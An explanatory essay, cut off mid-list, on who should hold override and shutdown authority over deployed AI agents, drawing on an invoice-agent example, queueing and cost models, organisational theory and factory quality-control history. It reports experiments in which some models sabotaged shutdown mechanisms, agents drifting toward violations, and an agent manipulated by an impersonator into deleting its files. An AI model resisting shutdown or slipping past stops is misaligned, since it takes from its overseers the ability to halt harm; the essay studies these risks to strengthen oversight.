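# Where human override and shutdown authority over deployed AI agents should sit

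## Who can stop an AI agent, and from where

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Agents write and run code, answer customers, book travel and move money. Usually a person gives the agent a task and checks the result later. If the agent does something wrong in the meantime, someone has to notice, decide to stop it, and have a way to do so. The power to stop it can lie with the person working alongside the agent, a central team that watches many agents, the company that supplies the model, or a government. Who holds that power affects how soon the harm ends and how much useful work is stopped as well.

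A manufacturing company might have several hundred suppliers who email their invoices. An AI agent reads each invoice, checks it against the purchase order, enters it in the accounts and instructs the bank to pay. Then a supplier changes the layout of its payment reminders, and the agent starts to treat them as new invoices and pays some bills twice.

### From the model's output to the payment

The model inside the agent only takes in and returns text, so it cannot pay anyone itself. It reads its instructions, the invoice and the purchase order, and once it has matched the invoice, it returns a request in a fixed format to pay a certain amount into a certain account. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads that request and acts on it. The harness holds the credentials, the passwords and digital keys for the company's accounting system and bank account. It sends the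 payment instruction and the key to the bank, whose computers check the key and the balance and then transfer the money.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of halting machines and AI systems, concludes from this chain that conventional measures will halt the harness whatever the model produces, because the harness is conventional software. The company can revoke a credential, close an account or cut a connection.

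This matters because a model's output may work against a stop. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. Most resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that take priority over a user's messages. These were staged tests, and a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios put the rate of shutdown resistance near 16%. Even so, an instruction telling the invoice agent to stop making payments when asked is a weak control. A bank key that the company can withdraw without the agent's cooperation is a much better one, as long as the agent can't issue itself another.

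### Monitoring, override and stop

Monitoring means watching what an agent does, live or from records, without changing it. An accounts clerk who scans the day's outgoing payments is monitoring. An override replaces or blocks one decision while the agent keeps running. For example, the clerk deletes a second payment to the same supplier from the queue, and the agent goes on to the next invoice. A stop ends the agent's work on the current batch of invoices, all of the agent's work, or the work of every agent in the company.

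*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats both override and stop as forms of intervention, which depends on effective monitoring. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Even an attentive clerk lacks the relevant information if the screen shows amounts but no invoice numbers.

An override that deletes one duplicate payment doesn't keep the agent from misreading reminders, so the next reminder will produce another duplicate. A stop ends the misreading, but it also leaves several hundred correct invoices unpaid until someone restarts the agent or does the work by hand.

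Stopping the agent does not bring back money it has already sent. Perez calls this the blind spot of stopping, because no halt anywhere in the system undoes effects the agent has already produced outside its own execution environment, such as payments placed, messages sent and records changed. The company has to ask the supplier separately for a refund, which depends on the supplier's goodwill. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about rollbacks, the usual software remedy of restoring an earlier state, which may not work for agents whose actions are consequential and irreversible. A rollback can restore the company's accounts to how they were on Monday morning, but it cannot reverse the bank transfer.

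A halt can also be partial. Perez distinguishes six sites at which someone can interrupt a running agent, and each leaves something over:

- If the model produces no further output, the harness may still carry out instructions already issued.
- If the harness loses its access to the bank, it may retry, or send the payment through another tool that it can still reach.
- If the harness's server goes down, someone can start the harness again elsewhere.
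- If the servers that run the model no longer answer, the harness keeps running with its earlier requests under way.
- The processors under the model are a possible site too, but export controls, the existing public lever there, govern who may acquire chips and do not reach their operation.
- Cutting the electricity may corrupt the logs that would show which payments went out.

The problem grows when an agent hands parts of its work to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent is an orchestrator that directs a separate sub-agent for each group of suppliers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a recursive shutdown, in which the orchestrator signals its sub-agents to shut down when it does. Because that signal can fail, the same framework adds time limits, so that any sub-agents left running expire on their own, and caps on the number of sub-agents and the resources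 they can use.

### Seeing the problem, the right to stop it, and the means

On Monday evening a supplier calls the clerk to say that the same bill has arrived twice. The clerk now knows something is wrong, but under the company's rules only the finance director may suspend payments, and the director is on a plane. The systems administrator could withdraw the bank key in a minute, but doesn't know about the duplicates and has no right to stop payments.

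Stop authority is the recognised right to order an AI agent to stop, and stop capacity is the technical means to carry out that order. Suppose a clerk knows that an agent is causing harm, a director has the authority to stop it, and an administrator has the capacity. Each hand-over between them lengthens the stop time, which starts at the agent's first harmful action and includes the time taken to detect the harm, report it, decide to stop the agent and carry out the decision.

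Perez regards this scattering as the central problem with agents. The party with legal authority to stop a system may lack the technical capacity, the party best placed to recognise the danger may have neither, and the party that profits from the system may have no incentive to interrupt it. In one of his scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the house is a child with no account on the system.

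Perez's data suggest that what is missing when an AI system isn't stopped depends on the type of harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept for analysis, about 80% contained no stop. This figure may overstate how often stops are missing, because a stop that came early enough to prevent harm would seldom enter a database of harms. Where a stop was possible but absent, the reason differed. In cases of informational, economic and societal harm, usually no one had the legal or institutional authority to order a stop, whereas in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, the technical capacity was usually missing. This split is more useful than the 80% figure because it implies that giving someone the right to stop an agent will often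 achieve little until someone also builds the means to do it.

Organisations often deliberately separate the people who use an AI system from those who can stop it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, describes a typical arrangement. Users exchange data with the system and can report problems to the oversight staff. Only the oversight staff intervene on the system, by shutting it down or correcting it, and they take instructions from superiors who have no direct access to it. Restricting who can halt a system leaves fewer people for an attacker to deceive, bribe or threaten. Perez describes a documented case of an agent without such boundaries. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over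 its administrative privileges.

The right to stop an agent can sometimes provide the means to stop it. In the common law, a principal (the person or firm for whom an agent acts) ends the relationship by revoking the agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes applying this rule to AI agents through contracts that require participating businesses to refuse any agent that no longer holds a valid credential. The manufacturer would revoke the invoice agent's authority, and the bank would reject the agent's next instruction even if the agent were still running. This is still a proposal, and it would protect the manufacturer only in dealings with businesses that had joined the scheme.

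### The possible holders

Six parties could hold some of this power over the invoice agent. The table lists them in order of distance from the payment, nearest first.

| Holder | What they can see | What they can halt |
|---|---|---|
| User (the accounts clerk) | Single invoices and payments, and the history with each supplier | One payment, or the task the clerk started |
| Workflow supervisor (the head of the payments office) | The whole payment queue, across clerks | The payment run, with a return to manual payment |
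| Company security team | Logs and credentials of all the company's agents, but little about suppliers | Any agent in the company, by withdrawing its keys |
| Model provider | Requests and outputs that pass through its servers, from many customers | The model's answers, for one customer or for all; the harness runs on |
| Infrastructure operator (cloud, data centre, power) | Whether machines are running and how heavily, seldom what the work is for | The machines under the harness or the model, with whatever else depends on them |
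| Public authority | What companies report and investigators find | Nothing directly; it can order the others to act |

The first two work at or near the point of action, where the agent's action takes effect. Inside a company, the security team usually holds central authority, meaning stop authority held by people who oversee many agents and take no part in their tasks. The last three are outside the company and normally involve more than one firm, because the harness and the model usually run on different firms' servers.

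People farther from an AI agent can generally stop more agents, but with less precision. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any company whose invoice agent ran on one of them would have lost it that day, even if the agent was working properly. Public bodies can also act in advance by requiring companies to build in a stop that someone nearer to the agent will use.

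### Air traffic control as a case of shared authority

Authority can sit in more than one place. Gaube and colleagues illustrate their framework with air traffic control, in a design exercise that includes no observations from a control room. In their example, AI tools forecast traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, predict aircraft paths, warn of collisions and recommend ways to avoid them. Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace and may accept, change or override a recommendation. Supervisors watch several sectors at once, monitor the tools and the controllers' workload, and can merge or split sectors when traffic is uneven.

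The exercise is less clear about who may switch a tool off. In one passage, both controllers and supervisors have the authority to disable malfunctioning systems, while in another, decisions about activating and deactivating systems may fall to supervisors. Gaube and colleagues name unclear responsibilities between the two as a way oversight can fail. An override affects one sector and leaves little to dispute. Disabling a shared tool changes the work of controllers in several sectors, some of whom may have seen nothing wrong with it. Aircraft cannot stop in flight, so these controllers must keep guiding them with manual procedures, whereas the manufacturer can usually delay its invoices.

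### At the point of action or at the centre

One view holds that stop authority belongs with those closest to the work. They often see the harm first. Perez notes that banks, hospitals and airlines encounter AI incidents before the model's provider does. They also know what activity is normal. A burst of large payments on the last day of the quarter may alarm a security analyst, but the clerk knows that it happens every quarter. And they can halt only what is going wrong, without waiting for approval from above.

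The opposing view is that the authority should sit with an independent centre that sees the whole picture. Perez argues that the common failure in realistic settings is drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it crosses a line. No single step gives anyone at the point of action a reason to intervene, but in one study he cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. People beside the agent also tire, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies the volume of agents' activity as a cause of both fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output because a machine produced it. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can also reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

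People may not use a stop control even when it is within reach and they have the right to use it. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes riders walked past him and a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about training, but they suggest that people use local authority more readily once they have been told plainly that they have it.

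Centralising shutdown authority has a different weakness, because a single body with power over every site where an agent can be halted would have to keep channels open to each site, sequence the interventions and check that all had taken effect. Perez, who makes this point about public regulators, prefers to leave the capacity to stop agents where it is. Whoever controls a site would have a duty to maintain a working stop there and to use it when ordered, including by another party.

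Much of the disagreement arises because errors first become visible in different places. If the invoice agent pays one supplier twice, the supplier calls and the clerk has all the evidence needed. If it overpays three hundred suppliers by a few dollars each, no clerk has reason to check, few suppliers will complain, and the loss may be visible only to someone who adds up payments across the whole company.

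## What delay, missing information and mistaken stops cost

Where a company places stop authority affects three problems: harm continues while people detect a fault and decide how to respond, the person who decides may lack a fact that someone else knows, and some stops halt an agent that was working properly. An arrangement that reduces one of these problems often makes another worse. The invoice agent example illustrates the size of these tradeoffs, and all its amounts, rates and probabilities are illustrative.

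### The four parts of stop time

Detecting the harm, passing the news on, deciding and carrying out the stop can take very different amounts of time. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying duplicates at $100 a minute. A supplier notices after four hours and calls the clerk. The clerk takes 30 minutes to reach the finance director, the director takes 20 minutes to check the story, and the administrator needs one minute to withdraw the bank key. If the harm arrives at a steady rate, the loss is that rate multiplied by the stop time:

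$100 × (240 + 30 + 20 + 1) = $29,100

A faster kill switch would save less than $100 here, because carrying out the stop takes only a minute. A program that compares invoice numbers and raises an alarm after 10 minutes would save $23,000. Letting the clerk suspend payments without asking anyone would save up to $5,000. Changing who has the authority to stop an agent mainly shortens the time spent reporting a fault and deciding whether to stop, so it helps little when a company takes hours to notice the fault.

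The rate of harm can change over time. An agent that deletes a customer database does all its damage in the first seconds, so only a check before the action would help. Other harms grow, for example when a faulty agent starts sub-agents that repeat its mistake. If the loss per minute doubles every half hour, cutting the stop time from two hours to one reduces the total loss by four-fifths, compared with half if the loss per minute were constant.

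### How a central desk slows down

A company that sends every alert to a central team adds a queue to the stop time. Queueing theory gives the average delay in the simplest case:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of alerts a reviewer can handle in an hour, λ is the number that arrive in an hour, and W is the average time in hours from an alert's arrival to the reviewer's decision. A reviewer who handles 30 alerts an hour spends two minutes on each. At 24 arrivals an hour, W is a sixth of an hour, or 10 minutes, including eight minutes of waiting. At 29 arrivals an hour, about a fifth more, W is an hour, which is six times as long. At $100 a minute, this raises the cost of centrally reviewing one real fault from $1,000 to $6,000. At 30 or more arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing.

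The delay rises steeply because a reviewer can't save idle minutes for later. At 24 alerts an hour, the reviewer is free a fifth of the time and uses those gaps to catch up after a busy spell. At 29, there are hardly any gaps, so every busy spell leaves a backlog that lasts for hours.

The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes alerts in order of arrival. It also assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently, that handling times follow an exponential distribution with a two-minute average, and that the queue has had time to settle. At 29 alerts an hour, settling takes days, so a reviewer who starts each morning with an empty list would see shorter delays than the formula gives. But real alerts often come in bursts, which lengthens the delays. If a large supplier changes its reminder layout, every agent that reads it may trigger an alert on the same morning. *From Language Models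 to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, lists correlated failure among the drawbacks of organising agents in groups. Remote staff who help robotaxis have a similar problem when many cars need help at once.

If a second reviewer shared the 29 alerts an hour, the average time per alert would fall to less than three minutes, under the same assumptions. Each reviewer would be idle about half the time, which a manager under pressure to cut costs may find hard to defend. Sorting alerts by urgency costs less, but it helps only if serious faults look serious before anyone has examined them.

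### What the person deciding may not know

Even a reviewer with an empty queue can decide wrongly because the clerk knows something the reviewer doesn't. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that a central planning board could never gather all the knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which steamer is sailing half empty. Statistics don't solve the problem, because whoever compiles them must lump together items that differ in location, quality and other details that may settle a particular decision. A chart at the manufacturer's head office, for example, might show that payments to one supplier had doubled in a week, but not that the supplier had just delivered two new machines. Hayek concluded that decisions that depend on such details had to be left to the "man on the spot".

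Hayek thought the person on the spot needs to know how a decision fits into the wider economy, as well as the local facts. In a market, prices supply much of that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. A company's AI agents have no equivalent of a price. The closest substitute for the clerk might be a running count of other offices that have paused the same agent that day, which would show that something was wrong without explaining what.

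Hayek wrote about how an economy adapts to constant small changes, and he assumed that the people with the knowledge would end up making the decisions. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, asked how that happens inside a firm, where employees can't buy and sell the right to decide. They called knowledge specific if it is costly to transfer between people and general if it is inexpensive to transfer, with most knowledge in between. A transfer counts only if the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it. Forwarding the invoice agent's entire log to the security team would therefore transfer very little knowledge.

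A firm can bring knowledge and authority together by moving the knowledge to the person who decides or by moving the decision to the person who knows. Jensen and Meckling noticed that moving knowledge often takes much more work than it appears to after an accident, because nobody knows beforehand which fact will be critical. The clerk could have told the security team in one sentence that the supplier changed its reminders on Monday. But nobody knew on Monday that this would matter, so the clerk would have had to report every small change by every supplier, and the security team would have had to read it all. The firm should compare the work of all that reporting and reading with the drawbacks of letting the clerk decide.

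Letting the clerk decide also has a drawback, because the clerk's interests may differ from the company's. Jensen and Meckling drew two curves to show how costs change as a decision moves down from the chief executive's office. The cost of poor information falls until the decision reaches the people with the relevant knowledge, while the cost of conflicting objectives rises at an increasing rate. The best place for the decision is the level where the combined cost is lowest. Since that level is usually above the best-informed person, even a well-designed firm makes some decisions with poor information and some with poor motives. A payments supervisor whose bonus depends on clearing all invoices by Friday has a reason to leave a doubtful agent running, so it can be better to give shutdown authority to someone free of that pressure, even if they know less about the work.

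The firm can also divide the decision. Jensen and Meckling separated the right to propose and carry out an action from the right to approve and monitor it. Under this split, the clerk could pause the invoice agent at once, and the security team could decide when it may start again.

Better technology can shift the best place to make a decision towards the centre or towards local staff. Jensen and Meckling give an example of each from American retailing in the 1980s. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to send detailed sales information to headquarters, which then gave shops daily and even hourly directions. J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to local store managers, who could then choose stock for their own customers. Similarly, complete, searchable logs of what agents do strengthen the case for central decisions, while a screen that shows each clerk what is happening to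 similar agents elsewhere strengthens the case for letting the clerk decide.

Automatic limits are a third option besides the clerk and the centre, but someone has to write them in advance. Jensen and Meckling warned that rules written without local knowledge forbid good actions along with bad ones. A block on payments above $50,000 would stop some frauds, but it would also stop the payment for the new machines. They thought fixed rules worked well against behaviour that almost never serves the firm, such as theft. A ban on the invoice agent creating a new bank key for itself would be a good candidate for such a rule.

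### A fault spread across many agents

Sometimes no one person has enough information to know that a stop is needed. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each make 100 payments a day and get 1% of them wrong. An update to the model they share raises the error rate to 1.5%. A clerk who checks every payment by one agent would find an average of one error a day before the update and 1.5 afterwards. Even before the update, the clerk would find two or more errors on about one day in four, so finding two in a day is only weak evidence that the error rate has risen.

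A central team that counts errors across all 100,000 payments would see the daily total rise from about 1,000 to about 1,500. If the errors are independent, chance alone would seldom move the total by more than about 60. The team could therefore be almost certain by the end of the first day that something had changed.

Jensen and Meckling called this "assembled knowledge". They wrote that a merchant who wants to fill one half-empty freighter needs to know about that ship, but someone thinking of going into the business of filling freighters needs to know how many there are and which routes they follow. The central team can assemble its total only after clerks or suppliers find the errors and report them, and the total doesn't identify which 1,500 payments are wrong. But the total is a single number that the team can easily send to every clerk, so clerks could sometimes stop a fault that only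 the centre can detect.

### How sure to be before stopping

Neither the clerk nor the central team will usually be certain that an agent is faulty. Let p be the probability of a fault, C the cost of a mistaken stop, and H the net harm that a justified stop averts, after subtracting the costs of the stop itself. Stopping then brings a gain of H with probability p and a loss of C with probability 1 − p. It is better than carrying on when

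pH > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + H) > C, so the rule is to stop if

p > C/(C + H)

The table applies the rule to a fault that would cost $5,000 in an agent whose unnecessary pause costs $50.

| What the stop halts | C | H | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent that may be faulty | $50 | $5,000 | about 1% |
| 1,000 agents, to catch one fault | $50,000 | $5,000 | about 91% |
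| 1,000 agents that would all share the fault | $50,000 | $5,000,000 | about 1% |

The 91% figure favors the mass stop because it assumes that a justified stop saves $5,000 after subtracting the cost of idling the 999 healthy agents. If $5,000 is all the damage the faulty agent would do, stopping every agent loses money even when the fault is certain, because idling the healthy agents costs $49,950.

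If the company knows that some of its 1,000 agents are faulty but can't tell which, halting all of them is worthwhile once at least 10 have the fault, which is again about 1%. A central team therefore needs good evidence of how widely a fault has spread before halting every agent, whereas a clerk needs only reasonable suspicion to pause a single agent.

A low threshold produces many mistaken stops. Suppose that on a given day one of the 1,000 agents is faulty, and a monitoring program flags it together with 19 healthy ones. Each flagged agent has a 5% chance of being the faulty one, which is well above the 1% threshold, so the clerks should pause all 20. The 19 mistaken stops will cost $950 in total, but the other stop will prevent a $5,000 loss. If the company judged its staff by the share of their stops that were justified, it would discourage a policy that saves it $4,050 a day.

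The clerks could instead leave the flagged agents running and ask a central reviewer. Suppose the damage accumulates at $100 a minute for 50 minutes, and the reviewer is always right. If the delay averages 10 minutes, as it does at 24 alerts an hour, the reviewer prevents about $4,000 of the damage on average and makes no mistaken stops, which is almost as good as pausing all 20 at once. If the delay averages an hour, the answer usually comes too late to prevent anything. But if a mistaken stop cost $500 instead of $50, pausing all 20 would lose $4,500 overall, and the company should wait for the reviewer even at the longer delay. The case for local authority over asking first is therefore strongest where stops are cheap and easy to reverse, and it weakens as mistaken stops become more expensive.

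C can include more than lost work. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button unnecessarily can injure riders, because the escalator stops immediately. Estimates of C and H also depend on who makes them. A supervisor whose budget bears only a tenth of the $5,000 would set the threshold at about 9% and leave all the flagged agents running. A security analyst who is blamed for breaches but never for idle agents has the opposite incentive and will stop too many agents.

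### When a system needs central and local control at once

So far the company could choose where to put the decision. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* summarises a theory, first published in 1984, that some systems need both central and local control but may be unable to have both at once. The theory grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and rests on two properties of a system.

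A system is interactively complex if small failures can combine in ways its designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex, whereas a fault in the middle of an assembly line is unlikely to interact with one near the end. A system is tightly coupled if its steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so that a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. Dams are tightly coupled but not complex. In a university, which is complex, someone can usually find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision, so the coupling is loose.

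Perrow argues that tightly coupled systems need central control because events move fast and only the top of the organisation can see the state of the whole system. But he says complex systems need local control, since only operators close to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small failures. He found that risky systems were generally too centralised, though he granted that immediate central responses had advantages. The only remedy he could see was extensive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

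Three Mile Island supports only part of this argument. It shows that complexity can defeat a prepared response, but the operators closest to the equipment did not understand the problem either. Four failures occurred together, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived worked out what was happening and so prevented a complete meltdown.

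The main reply to Perrow comes from research on high-reliability organisations, which carry out dangerous work with very few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but events on the flight deck can move too fast for anyone to consult it. Even the lowest-ranked sailor there has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately if something is wrong. Superiors may review or criticise the decision afterwards, but they don't punish a sailor for a mistaken stop, and they often praise a correct one in public. The hierarchy is still used for other purposes, including disputes over the next day's flight plan that the units cannot settle among themselves.

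Authority on a carrier can therefore pass to different people depending on the situation, partly because stopping an operation takes less understanding than fixing it. A sailor who sees a loose cable has to know that something is wrong, but does not have to work out how four failures have interacted. The arrangement works less well where stopping leaves a dangerous process running, as in a reactor whose core still needs cooling after a shutdown.

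The Navy's flexibility requires continual crew training and redundancy, according to Rochlin and colleagues. As many as a dozen people listen to the same radio traffic for anything out of place, and some units normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another fails, much like the second reviewer who is idle half the time. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. An office clerk who encounters a faulty agent once a year gets far less practice than these crews.

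Later work limits how far the carrier findings extend. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that the original studies looked at parts of larger organisations, which may not represent the whole. Perrow, who is a party to this dispute, reports that Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability account inadequate. Still, Sagan's finding is a reason not to assume that a rule that works on a flight deck will work in every organisation that adopts it.

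Redesign may be easier for AI agents than for reactors. Perez regards agentic AI as complex and tightly coupled, but a company can loosen some of that coupling. Perrow cites air traffic control, which became less tightly coupled once technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes. The manufacturer could hold each of the invoice agent's payments for two hours before the bank executes it. Suppliers would be paid slightly later, but the clerk would have time to ask about a suspicious invoice. Even if the clerk had to wait an hour for the central reviewer, the reviewer would usually respond before the money left.

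## Factories: inspection taken from the worker and the stop cord given back

Factories had to choose between local and central control long before anyone used AI agents. In the early twentieth century, American manufacturers moved the job of judging quality from workers to separate inspectors. Decades later, Toyota gave part of that job back to assembly workers, with a cord they could pull to call for help and, if the help failed, to stop the line.

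### How inspection left the workbench

A craftsman inspected his own goods and sold most of them locally, so customers knew who to go to when something broke. Juran (1995), in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States*, recounts how factories then split each craft into small tasks and hired full-time inspectors. These inspectors reported to the production supervisors, so the supervisors who needed the output had authority over the people who could reject it.

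In *Shop Management* (1903), the American engineer Frederick Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and placed in a planning department. Its clerks would send each worker written instructions on the tools, cuts and times for every job.

Taylor wanted a separate inspector because a foreman, or gang boss, had to check the quality of the work, which takes care and honesty, and keep the men working fast, which takes drive. He thought one person rarely had both temperaments, so he divided the job among eight specialists, including a speed boss who pushed the pace and an inspector whom both the workmen and the speed boss had to satisfy. When Taylor introduced the inspector at the Midvale Steel Company in the early 1880s, he told him to go straight to the men instead of through the gang boss. In larger shops, Taylor wanted a chief inspector over the other inspectors.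 If two bosses could not agree, their superiors would settle the dispute.

Taylor's inspector still worked in the shop, close to the lathes, and his power to refuse a part amounted to an override. Taylor also insisted that a factory get inspection working smoothly before pressing the men for more output. He warned that quality would otherwise probably fall.

Quality did fall, according to the American Society for Quality's *The History of Quality*. Factory managers responded by creating central inspection departments to keep defective products from customers. Juran adds that they moved inspectors from the production supervisors to a chief inspector, which the supervisors bitterly opposed. Radford soon published a management book on the subject, *The control of quality in manufacturing* (1922).

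### The case for an independent inspector

The main reason to take inspection out of production is that production staff have incentives to pass bad work. Juran writes that in the 1920s, production departments at the Hawthorne Works, a huge Bell System telephone equipment plant, had to meet the schedule, achieve high productivity and maintain piecework earnings, which depended on how many parts each worker finished. A worker could lose pay by stopping to examine a doubtful part, but an inspector from another department could reject it without losing anything. A Quality Magazine columnist still argues on these grounds that quality staff should be free of management pressure to do what is best for production.

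A separate department does not remove all of that pressure. During the Second World War, the US armed forces gave their coveted Army-Navy "E" award to contractors for meeting delivery schedules. After the war, manufacturers put volume first to satisfy customers who had waited years for cars and appliances, and they continued to do so after the shortage ended. Companies then raised the status of their quality departments, but the head of quality typically reported to the vice president for manufacture, who was also responsible for output. Commercial Motor's *Quality Control* (1960) complained that some British vehicle makers with full order books were still neglecting inspection. A company security team has a similar weakness if its head reports to the executive in charge of rolling out AI agents.

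Specialists can also measure better. Hawthorne's inspectors already judged batches by testing samples, and from 1926 a joint committee with Bell Telephone Laboratories put this practice on a mathematical footing. Suppose an inspector draws 50 parts from a large batch and accepts the batch if no more than one is defective. If a share p of the batch is defective, the chance of acceptance is

(1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹

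Under this plan, a batch with 2% defects passes about 74% of the time, and one with 10% defects passes about 3% of the time. If the company accepts 2% defects, the plan rejects about one good batch in four, which is equivalent to a mistaken stop. Allowing more defects in the sample would pass more good batches but also more bad ones. A foreman who glances at a few parts runs the same two risks without knowing how large they are.

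### What the separation cost

Workers lost much of their responsibility for quality when inspection was taken away from them. Juran writes that when defective goods reached customers, upper managers commonly asked the chief inspector, "Why did you let this get out?" and less often asked the production manager why he had made the product that way. Many people came to believe that quality was the inspection department's job. At its peak around 1928, Hawthorne had more than 40,000 employees, and 5,200 of them, about one in eight, worked in the quality department.

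Inspectors at the end of the process also found faults late. Hawthorne grouped its machines by type, so parts waited a long time between departments. If a badly set lathe makes 60 parts an hour and an inspector sees the first of them after 24 working hours, the lathe has already made 1,440 bad parts. The inspector can see that a hole is off-centre but may not know why, and by then the operator may have forgotten that the lathe had started making an odd noise. What the operator heard is specific knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense, useful at the lathe but hard to recover later.

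W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who lectured to Japanese executives in 1950, later told managers to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, an essay that applies his advice to AI, explains that an inspector finds defects but does nothing to prevent them. Juran complained that companies had no organised way to improve their processes and only a vague idea of who should prevent defects. Both objected to relying on inspection, which is different from wanting to abolish it. Juran also acknowledged that many American goods earned a good reputation under the old system. Its weaknesses did little commercial harm while competitors shared them.

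### Control charts and the decision to intervene

Workers can prevent defects only if they know when a process has gone wrong. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave them a way to tell. *Quality Control Charts* (1926) explains that no manufacturer can make every unit identical, however carefully the staff work, because temperature, humidity, machine wear and the condition of the workers all produce small variations. *Quality Control* (1927) gives methods for testing whether a product varies more than chance would explain. If it does, there is an assignable cause, such as a chipped tool, that someone may be able to find and remove.

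Suppose a lathe turns rods that should be 10 mm thick, and chance makes individual rods vary with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. Every hour the operator measures four rods and plots their average on a chart. Averages of four vary half as much as single rods, so their standard deviation is 0.01 mm. The control limits usually lie three of these standard deviations on either side of the target:

10 ± 3 × 0.02/√4 = 10 ± 0.03 mm

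The operator need not act on an average of 10.02 mm but should look for a cause at 10.04 mm. The table compares these limits with a narrower pair, assuming the variation is normally distributed.

| Control limits | Samples between false alarms, on average | Samples needed to notice that rods have become 0.02 mm too thick, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.02 mm | about 22 | about 2 |
| ±0.03 mm | about 370 | about 6 |

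With hourly samples, the narrower limits would catch a bad setting four hours sooner but interrupt a correctly set lathe about every 22 hours. That may be worthwhile if checking the lathe takes a minute, but the wider limits are probably better if it takes half a day.

An operator can also do harm by adjusting the lathe while the rods are still within the limits. Suppose the operator resets it after every rod to cancel the whole of the last error. Each new rod's error is then its own chance error minus the previous rod's. This doubles the variance, so the standard deviation rises by about 41%. A clerk who rewrites an AI agent's instructions after every odd result could similarly make its work less consistent.

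*Refined quality control speeds up production* (1944) distinguishes control limits, which come from how the process behaves, from specification limits, which define an acceptable product. If customers accept rods between 9.90 and 10.10 mm, the operator can notice a slipping lathe while almost every rod is still good. But if they accept only 9.98 to 10.02 mm, nearly a third of the rods will fail even when the lathe works as well as it ever has. The operator can't correct that by watching more closely, so managers have to buy a better lathe or agree a different specification. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), Deming concluded that the control chart gives the individual worker a signal and shows which level is responsible for acting.

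Hawthorne showed little interest in the charts. Juran explains that the plant had more basic problems, including its layout and long delays. Most of its gauges also gave only a pass or a fail, which was enough to sort parts but left few measurements to plot. The sampling tables, which helped the central inspectors, were much more successful. The US government taught both methods to contractors during the war, but most of the resulting programmes failed a later test of value for money. The programmes left behind a new kind of specialist, the quality control engineer, and a new central department to employ them. The charts could have moved decisions to the machine operator, but they ended up largely under the control of staff elsewhere.

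### From the loom to the cord

Toyota's approach began with a loom that stopped automatically when a thread broke, built by Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded the car company. According to IndustryWeek's *Toyota's Jidoka Principle and the Future of Work* (2025), flawed cloth no longer piled up, and workers no longer had to watch the looms constantly. Willis (2015), in *The Andon Cord*, dates the automatic loom to 1924 but says it stopped for a broken needle, an unlikely part for a weaving machine.

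Toyota calls the principle jidoka, or automation with a human touch. The machine detects an abnormality, stops and alerts a person, who decides what to do next. The loom detected faults in the same place as it stopped the work, so it stopped almost immediately. Automatic detection works only for faults that a designer has foreseen and can build a mechanism to detect. On a car assembly line, people were more likely than a machine to notice a missing clip or a badly fitting door, so Toyota needed a way for them to stop the line.

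It used a signalling system called andon, after a type of Japanese paper lantern. Mark Graban, a consultant on manufacturing methods, quotes Toyota's own description in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). In Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), he adds details from a manual by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. Together they give the following sequence:

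1. A worker who notices a problem pulls a rope above the line or pushes a button.
2. An alarm sounds, a yellow light comes on, and a numbered lamp shows the team leader which station needs help. The line keeps moving.
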